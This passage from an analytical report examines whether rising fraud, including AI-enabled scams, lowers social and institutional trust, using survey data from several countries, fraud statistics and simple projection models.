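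A change in the survey's wording may explain part of the early rise. In 2003 and 2005 the survey asked about trust in strangers, and from 2010 it asked whether people agreed that "most people in this society can be trusted". Chinese respondents often think of familiar people when they hear "most people", so the new wording could have raised reported trust by itself. It cannot explain the climb after 2017, because the question stayed the same.

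Xia and colleagues found that Chinese fraud victims lost trust for up to two years, and their data cover much of the period in which Gao and Ma found rising trust. Both findings can be true, because victims may trust less than they otherwise would have while trust rises in the country as a whole.

### Australia, the closest match to the prediction

Of the countries in the table, only Australia had both more fraud and less trust in recent years. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *General Social Survey* (2026), which is separate from the American survey of the same name, found that the share of respondents who considered most people trustworthy was 55% in 2019, 61% in 2020 and 50% in 2025. The Bureau warns that 2020 was a pandemic year. The drop since 2019 is about 0.1 SD.

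Biddle and Gray (2026), in *Steady, but not recovering*, found a similar pattern in a separate poll. They combined three questions into a 0–10 score, including, according to ANU Reporter, the general trust question and one on whether most people would try to take advantage of you. The average score was 5.53 in October 2019, rose during the pandemic, and fell to 5.32 in June 2026, the lowest value of the decade. The share who said most people can be trusted fell more sharply than the other two measures.

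However, Australia also faced other pressures over these years. Biddle and Gray describe a terrorist attack at Bondi, a war in the Middle East and the rise in fuel prices that followed. The Bureau found that the share of households with a cash flow problem rose from 22% in 2019 to 25% in 2025. The share of people who saw family or friends from outside their household every week fell from 68% to 53%, and support for a society made up of different cultures fell from 81% to 75%. Any of these changes could be connected with lower trust, and the last suggests that some of the loss reflects attitudes to people from other backgrounds.

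The type of fraud that grew also makes a simple explanation less likely. Most of the increase was in card fraud, whose victims seldom deal with the fraudster, and 72% of them got all their money back. According to the Bureau, scams became slightly less common in the latest year.

### Why the comparison is weak

National averages of trust are too imprecise to show the effect of fraud on its victims. England and Wales have about 50 million people aged 16 or over. Even if each of the 4.2 million frauds in the year to March 2025 had a different victim, only about 8% of people were defrauded. If each victim lost 0.2 SD of trust, near the top of the range in the Australian panel, the national average would fall by 0.017 SD, which lowers the trusting share by less than one percentage point. The extra million frauds since the year before would account for about 0.2 points of that fall. Both changes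 are well within the margin of error of a survey of 1,000 people, which is about 3 points.

National trust would fall further if people who only hear about fraud also lost trust. A loss of 0.1 SD across the whole American population would lower the trusting share by about 5 points, which Pew's polls are large enough to detect. Pew's results have been flat since 2018, so a shared loss of that size is unlikely unless something else raised trust by a similar amount. This is the most useful finding from the national figures, because panel studies and comparisons of victims with non-victims cannot detect a loss that everyone shares.

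Other influences on trust are strong enough to hide the effect of fraud or be mistaken for it. One is generational replacement, in which younger people with different views gradually take the place of older ones. In Pew's 2023–24 poll, 44% of Americans aged 65 and over said that most people can be trusted, against 26% of those under 30. If young adults replace 1.5% of the adult population each year, and their trusting share is 18 points lower than that of the people who die, the national share falls by nearly 3 points a decade without anyone changing their mind. The true effect is smaller, because people tend to become more trusting as they grow older.

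Silver and colleagues find that Americans born more recently trust less than those born earlier did at the same age. Gao and Ma report a similar pattern for Chinese people born after 1975, with the lowest trust among those born around 1990. But a person's age is the survey year minus the birth year, so no model can separate the effects of age, survey year and birth year without assumptions.

Inequality and corruption are also plausible causes. Gao and Ma found that trust was lower when income inequality was higher, and higher when people trusted the government more. They tested seven such national characteristics with only nine survey years, far too few to separate the effects of each characteristic. If Rothstein is right that honest officials build trust, a government that reduced corruption could raise trust even while fraud grew.

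Trust may itself affect how much fraud there is. People who trust strangers buy from unknown sellers and answer unexpected calls, which gives fraudsters more opportunities. A country where most people are honest produces fewer fraudsters, although those who work from abroad can still reach it. The first effect would produce a positive correlation between fraud and trust across countries and the second a negative one, so the correlation could have either sign even if fraud had no effect on trust.

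There is some sign of the first effect within countries. About half of Americans with at least a master's degree say that most people can be trusted, compared with about a quarter of those with no more than a high school education, and graduates in England and Wales are among the groups more likely to be victims of fraud. Richer countries also have more trust, more payment cards and more online shopping, so a simple ranking of countries might misleadingly suggest that fraud increases trust.

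### Police, banks and government

Institutional trust changes faster than generalised trust, but there is no sign in the available series that it follows fraud more closely. Politics explains many of the largest swings. Between 2024 and 2026, a period that included a presidential election, the share of American Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% to 49%, while the share among Democrats fell from 72% to 41% (AP-NORC, 2026). Fraud could explain these opposite changes only if it affected the two parties' supporters very differently.

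Longer series show a decline too broad to blame on fraud. Just the Social Facts' *Long term, short term* (2025) finds that Americans' average confidence in the people running various institutions fell between 1967 and 2024 for every institution except organised labour. It compares only those two years, so it cannot show when the falls happened. More recently, some trust has risen. According to Scribner, trust in the news media went from 28% in 2025 to 33% in 2026, while convincing AI-made images and videos became easier to produce.

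Australia offers the best comparison of institutions. Trust in people, the police and the justice system all fell there between 2020 and 2025, but the largest fall was in trust in the healthcare system, according to SBS. Open Forum's *No money, no friends and no trust in others* puts that trust at 76% in 2020 and 61% in 2025. Hospitals do not investigate fraud or refund its victims. The pandemic may have raised trust in healthcare in 2020, and the fading of that goodwill would explain the pattern better than fraud does.

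Other Australian measures went up. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Trust in Australian public services Annual Report 2025* (2025) found that 62% trusted public services, four points more than a year before. The Scanlon Institute's *Mapping Social Cohesion 2025* (2025), a survey of more than 8,000 adults, found renewed trust in government. By June 2026, trust in every institution the Commission tracked had fallen again, in most cases back towards its February level. The Australian Public Service Commission (2026) recorded the largest drop for the electoral commission, which has nothing to do with fraud. Such shifts within a few months are much faster than any known change in the amount of fraud.

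Fraud should affect trust in banks more directly than trust in other institutions, because banks decide who gets a refund. American confidence in banks fell sharply around the 2008 financial crisis, but that reflects the banks' own failures and the recession. The Madoff study found no clear extra loss of confidence in banks near his victims. It would be useful to compare trust in banks that refund victims with trust in banks that do not, but no national series does this.

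The most relevant poll on confidence in the authorities is the Home Office's from 2022, in which 37% of people in Great Britain were very or fairly confident in the government's ability to protect the country from fraud, and 36% were confident in how the police and other law enforcement respond to it. On the institutional account, this confidence should link fraud to trust in strangers. But Ipsos ran the poll only once, before the recent jump in fraud, so there is no trend to compare with the victim survey.

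## What the evidence predicts if AI multiplies deception

National averages are too imprecise to show how fraud affects trust, so a forecast has to combine estimates of how many people fall victim each year, how much trust each victim loses, how long the loss lasts, and how much news of the fraud affects everyone else's trust. Of these, official statistics cover only the number of victims, and they include little information on how many of the frauds used AI.

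### How much fraud already involves AI

Fraud is growing in Britain and the United States. The Office for National Statistics estimates that people in England and Wales experienced 4.5 million frauds in the year to June 2026, 11% more than a year earlier. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, up from 2.6 million, and consumers reported losing $15.9 billion. Neither set of figures shows how many of these frauds used AI.

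The FBI has begun to count internet crime complaints that contain information related to AI. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 22,364 of them in 2025, with reported losses of $893 million. They made up 2.2% of all 1,008,597 complaints that year and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. In these scams, criminals use fake videos of celebrities and chat tools that hold thousands of different-looking conversations at once.

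The true share could be much higher, because victims seldom know how a scammer produced a message. The FBI notes that people lost more than $8 billion to investment scams overall, and takes the gap between the two figures as a sign that many victims did not realise AI was involved. But the same gap would also appear if most of those scams had not used AI. The count could also include some complaints that mention AI only because a fake investment scheme advertised an AI trading tool.

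The share of fraud reports that mention AI depends heavily on who collects them. The City of London Police, which leads on fraud nationally in Britain, says that reports in which victims mentioned AI rose from 193 in 2024–25 to 956 in 2025–26, and that the losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. Those 956 reports equal only about 0.3% of the roughly 299,000 frauds that the British public reported in the year to March 2025. American complainants mentioned AI about seven times as often, probably more because the forms and categories differ than because the criminals do. Part of the fivefold British rise may come from better recording and greater suspicion, since the reporting service changed in December 2025 and victims have heard more about deepfakes.

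Larger estimates of fraud losses do not settle how much of the fraud is AI-enabled. The FTC has estimated that, allowing for unreported cases, fraud may have cost American consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, about 16 times the reported losses, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that online crime cost $148.2 billion in 2025 and AI-enabled fraud $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both numbers are about seven times the FBI's, so the Federation seems to have multiplied them by the same factor, and its estimate adds no independent evidence about AI's share. For the EU, ASIS International's *Fraud Now Fastest Growing Area Organized Crime* gives losses of $64.1 billion in 2025 and cites Europol,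 the EU's police agency, for the claim in its title, but it does not separate out AI-enabled fraud.

INTERPOL (2026) reports that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods. AI could raise profits by helping fraudsters reach more victims or take more money from each, and these would affect trust differently. In the FBI's figures, the average loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Most of that difference exists because investment scams are common among AI-related complaints. Among investment scam complaints, the average loss was only about a fifth higher for those that mentioned AI.

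British banks' figures suggest that fraud is shifting towards persuasion. According to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, losses from purchase, investment and romance scams reached record highs in 2025. Losses from impersonation scams and from criminals posing as a company's boss fell to record lows, contrary to what stories about cloned voices would suggest. The shift towards persuasion continued in the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Cases in which criminals tricked people into sending a payment rose by 25% to 138,345, while cases of unauthorised fraud, such as the use of stolen card details, fell by 17% to 1.64 million. Victims' testimony suggests that persuasion harms trust more than card theft does.

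### What more victims would do to average trust

Let *v* be the share of people whom fraudsters cheat each year. Suppose each victim's trust falls by *d* for *T* years and then returns to normal. A person escapes fraud in any one year with probability 1 − *v*, and escapes for *T* years running with probability (1 − *v*)ᵀ, if the risk in one year does not depend on the last. The share of people who are recent victims is one minus this figure, so average trust is lower by

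[1 − (1 − *v*)ᵀ] · *d*.

The 4.5 million frauds in England and Wales affected at most 9% of people aged 16 and over, because some people were defrauded more than once. A *v* of 10% is therefore slightly high for the present. Xia and colleagues' Chinese panel suggests a *T* of about two years, and 0.1 SD is a starting value for *d*. With these values, 19% of people are recent victims, and average trust is 0.019 SD lower than it would be without fraud. If AI triples *v* to 30%, 51% are recent victims and average trust is 0.051 SD lower than without fraud. The extra fall of 0.032 SD would lower a trusting share of 40% by about 1.6 percentage points, too little for a survey of 1,000 people to detect. Fraud would take eleven or twelve years to reach a *v* of 30% at the latest growth rate of 11% a year, and four or five at the previous year's 31%.

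The value of *d* is an assumption because Xia and colleagues' abstract doesn't report the size of the loss. The nearest substitutes come from the Australian panel, where trust fell by 0.09 SD after a property crime, almost the same as the assumed value, and by 0.22 SD after a property crime and a major financial loss in the same year. In the German panel, there was no detectable loss after property crime, and using that result for *d* would make the whole projection close to zero.

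The table shows how many extra percentage points the trusting share would lose, starting from 40%, if *v* rose from 10% to 30%. The last column assumes that each fraud lowers a victim's trust by the same amount, so the average fall is *v*·*T*·*d*. The other two columns assume that a second fraud does not lower trust further while the victim is still recovering from the first.

| Years that trust stays low | *d* = 0.1 SD, further frauds add nothing | *d* = 0.22 SD, further frauds add nothing | *d* = 0.1 SD, every fraud adds |
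|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |

If being defrauded again does not lower a victim's trust further, the extra fall is smaller over ten years than over five, because at 10% a year about 65% of people would become victims within a decade anyway. The total effect also cannot exceed *d*, however common fraud becomes. If *d* is 0.1 SD, the trusting share would be about 5 percentage points lower than in a world without fraud, even if every adult were a recent victim. If *d* is 0.22 SD, it would be about 11 points lower. If every fraud adds to the damage, there is no such ceiling, and a long-lasting loss of trust becomes serious. The evidence on whether the damage accumulates is mixed. In Germany, repeated violence lowered trust about twice as much as a single incident, but repeated property crime had no detectable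 effect.

The formula also spreads the risk evenly across people, whereas fraud is concentrated on some of them, as it was among older people in China. If fraudsters cheated the same 30% of people every year, 30% rather than 51% would be recent victims after two years. Tripling *v* would then lower the trusting share by about 1 point, although repeat victims might lose much more trust than the average victim.

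Perhaps only victims who dealt with the fraudster lose trust in people. Victims had contact with the offender in about a fifth of the frauds in the Crime Survey, so fewer than 2% of adults a year are victims of this kind. If that figure tripled from 2% to 6% and each victim lost 0.22 SD of trust for two years, the share of people who trust others would fall by about 0.8 points. Tripling may be too low an estimate for this kind of fraud, because a scammer's time used to limit how many people he could talk to, and automated conversations remove that limit. A tenfold rise, to 20%, would lower the share who trust others by about 3.5 points.

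### What more stories would do

Because nearly everyone hears about fraud, news of it could lower average trust more than victimisation does, even if it affects each person less. In Liang's study, a story about a dishonest manager lowered trust by 0.43 SD within minutes. If a tenth of that effect persisted in everyone, the share of people who trust others would fall by about 2.1 points, compared with 1.6 points if the number of victims tripled. The tenth is a guess, since Liang asked about trust only once.

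How quickly the effect fades matters more than any other unknown. Suppose a story lowers trust by *s*, half of the effect disappears every *h* days, a new story arrives every *k* days, and the effects add up. Average trust is then lower by *s*·*h*/(*k*·ln 2), or about 1.44·*s*·*h*/*k*. With Liang's figure for *s*, one extra story a month, on top of whatever people already read, would have these effects:

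| Time for half the effect to fade | Lasting fall in average trust | Fall in a trusting share of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.02 SD | 1 point |
| 1 week | 0.14 SD | 7 points |
| 1 month | 0.62 SD | 30 points |

The bottom row is not credible, because it would mean that one additional bad story a month leaves only a tenth of people trusting others. Recent American history casts doubt on the middle row too. The losses people reported to the FBI grew from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, so the public presumably heard more about fraud. Yet when Pew interviewed the same Americans in March 2020 and February 2025, slightly more of them had started trusting others than had stopped.

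Either the effect of a story fades within days, or people get used to such stories and the effects do not add up. News may also leave people's overall picture of human honesty much the same, because newspapers have limited space and a report about a cloned voice may replace one about a burglary. If so, AI would change which dishonest people the public reads about, but not how many.

The effect of failed scam attempts on trust is harder to predict, because they are more personal than a news story but the target loses nothing. According to figures from the security company BioCatch in UK Finance's report, scam attempts at nine British financial institutions rose by 62% in 2025. Confirmed fraud cases across the industry rose by 11%. BioCatch sells fraud detection, and the two figures cover different institutions, but if attempts are growing much faster than successes, most of the extra deception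 people meet will be scams that they or their banks stop. Each attempt a person notices is a first-hand encounter with a dishonest stranger, so it should count in the tally that the learning account describes. Researchers have not measured how much a foiled scam lowers generalised trust.

### When past evidence would mislead

The projection holds *d* and *T* fixed while *v* rises, but more frequent fraud could change both. A victim who needs two years to recover has a 19% chance of being defrauded again in that time if *v* is 10%, and a 51% chance if it is 30%. Most victims in the existing panels probably recovered before being defrauded again, but about half would not if fraud tripled.

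On the other hand, each new fraud may hurt less as people come to expect it, and someone who gets ten fake calls a week learns almost nothing about other people's honesty from one more. The man in the earlier example, who had met 12 honest strangers out of 20, loses 2.9 percentage points of trust after one fraud, 2.6 after a second and 2.4 after a third. If the loss also depends on how surprising the fraud is, as Paxton and Glanville's laboratory results suggest, the losses would shrink faster.

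Trust could also hold steady for years and then change abruptly. Once fraud is so common that answering strangers is no longer worthwhile, the number of victims might fall, because people who ignore every unexpected message are hard to cheat. The projection would then predict a recovery in trust, even though people would no longer have the honest encounters that could restore it. Evidence from before the change would not predict it.

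The projection also leaves out deception that nobody discovers. A defrauded investor eventually notices that he can't withdraw his money, but someone who gives £20 to a fake charity, or exchanges friendly messages with an automated account that never asks for anything, may never learn the truth. The FBI received only 662 complaints about charity fraud in 2025, perhaps partly because donors rarely find out, and 19 of those complaints mentioned AI. Better fakes could therefore increase deception much faster than *v*, which includes only victims who know they were deceived. Trust might then stay high because people were unaware of the deception, and fall sharply if a scandal revealed its extent.

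AI may also reach relationships that older frauds left alone. In a "distress" scam, the caller imitates a relative in trouble and asks for money. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to such scams in 2025, under 1% of the AI-related losses in the FBI's figures, so they are still rare or rarely recognised. A mother who learns that a caller forged her son's voice has no reason to think worse of her son. She may doubt his next real call, but this is a loss of channel trust, and a family password could repair much of it. Studies of fraud and trust have concentrated on strangers and institutions, so it is unknown whether repeated impersonation would eventually make relatives more guarded with each other.

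Refunds, among other things, could keep *d* smaller than past studies imply. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most individuals whom criminals trick into making a domestic transfer, normally up to £85,000. In the first year they returned 88% of the losses that the rules covered. In the first half of 2026 they returned 65% of losses from all transfer scams, including international payments and payments by larger companies. In the Australian panel, a major financial loss accounted for about 60% of the combined effect of a financial loss and a property crime. If a full refund prevented the financial loss from lowering trust, it would therefore cut *d* from 0.22 to 0.09 SD, and the two-year figure in the first table from 3.4 points to 1.4, although it would not undo the betrayal and the criminals would still keep the money.

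Identity checks work earlier, by stopping the fraud. In the ONS survey for the year to March 2025, the share of people in England and Wales using two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone) rose from 39% to 48% in a year. The share who confirmed a payee's details before an online transfer rose from 41% to 45%. UK Finance wants the government to make online marketplaces verify their sellers. Its members have an interest in this, since they pay most of the refunds, but 58% of transfer scams in the first half of 2026 did begin on online platforms, as Business Quarter reports. These checks would let people go on dealing with strangers. They might do less to build trust in strangers, because a buyer whose parcel arrives may credit the marketplace.

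On the institutional account, how the authorities treat victims also matters. The City of London Police cut the average time for handling a report from 37 days to five between January and June 2026, and more than 180,000 victims received an outcome, which for some was an explanation of why the police had closed the case. Nearly three-quarters of the victims surveyed said the support and advice made them feel safer. Such treatment could protect trust in strangers if that trust depends more on officials' fairness than on punishment.

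### Competing forecasts

Some researchers expect AI to erode trust broadly. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) describes this in four layers. First, AI produces convincing text, images and voices. Criminals and propagandists use these to invent or steal identities, and chatbots keep up conversations under those identities. Finally, banks, courts, elections and newsrooms struggle because they rely on proofs that used to be hard to fake, such as a familiar voice or a plausible document. Ferrara argues that people may then reasonably disregard all digital evidence, even when it is genuine, and that everyone will spend more time and money on checking, which he calls an "epistemic tax". He also expects repeated exposure to realistic fakes to leave some people chronically distrustful and withdrawn.

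Ferrara's examples include a fraud in Hong Kong in early 2024, in which an employee authorised large transfers after a video meeting with apparent senior colleagues who were fabricated from public recordings. He chose such cases to cover a range of mechanisms, so they show that the process can happen but provide little evidence of how often it does.

Most of this forecast concerns channel trust and institutional trust. For generalised trust to fall too, people would have to blame others in general for the deception they meet online, as the residents who count messages instead of senders do, or conclude from institutions' failures that cheats go unpunished.

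Another forecast is that people will turn to sources and people they can verify. In the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* experiment, readers who took the AI quiz trusted the newspaper slightly less but were less likely to cancel their subscriptions, which supports this forecast. The spread of identity checks in Britain also supports it. Trust in unknown callers and unverified videos would fall, while trust in familiar newspapers, banks and friends would rise. Generalised trust would change little at first, but could weaken later if people met fewer strangers. Nobody has shown that fraud victims behave like these readers.

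Others expect little change. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and false news were overblown. They reasoned that false news was already plentiful and that its reach is limited by demand, which comes largely from a small minority, so a larger supply need not mean that people read more of it. The argument applies only partly to fraud, because scammers phone people who don't want to hear from them. But filters, banks and people's limited attention still limit how many attempts succeed, which may be why British scam attempts rose so much faster than confirmed cases. American trust also held steady while reported losses grew fivefold, which supports this forecast.

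The projections for victims fit the last two forecasts better than the first. If victims' trust falls by 0.1 to 0.22 SD for two years, even tripling the number of victims would lower the trusting share by only 2 to 3 percentage points. A general decline large enough to show up in surveys within a few years would also require bad news whose effects last for weeks and add up, repeated frauds that each do further damage, or a widespread retreat from dealing with strangers.

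Slow general erosion is much harder to rule out. Suppose constant deception doesn't change adults' trust, but people who grow up with it trust others 0.2 SD less for life, much as unemployment in youth had a lasting effect on trust in Switzerland. If young adults replace 1.5% of the adult population each year, the share of adults who trust others would fall by only about 1.5 percentage points in ten years and about 6 in forty.
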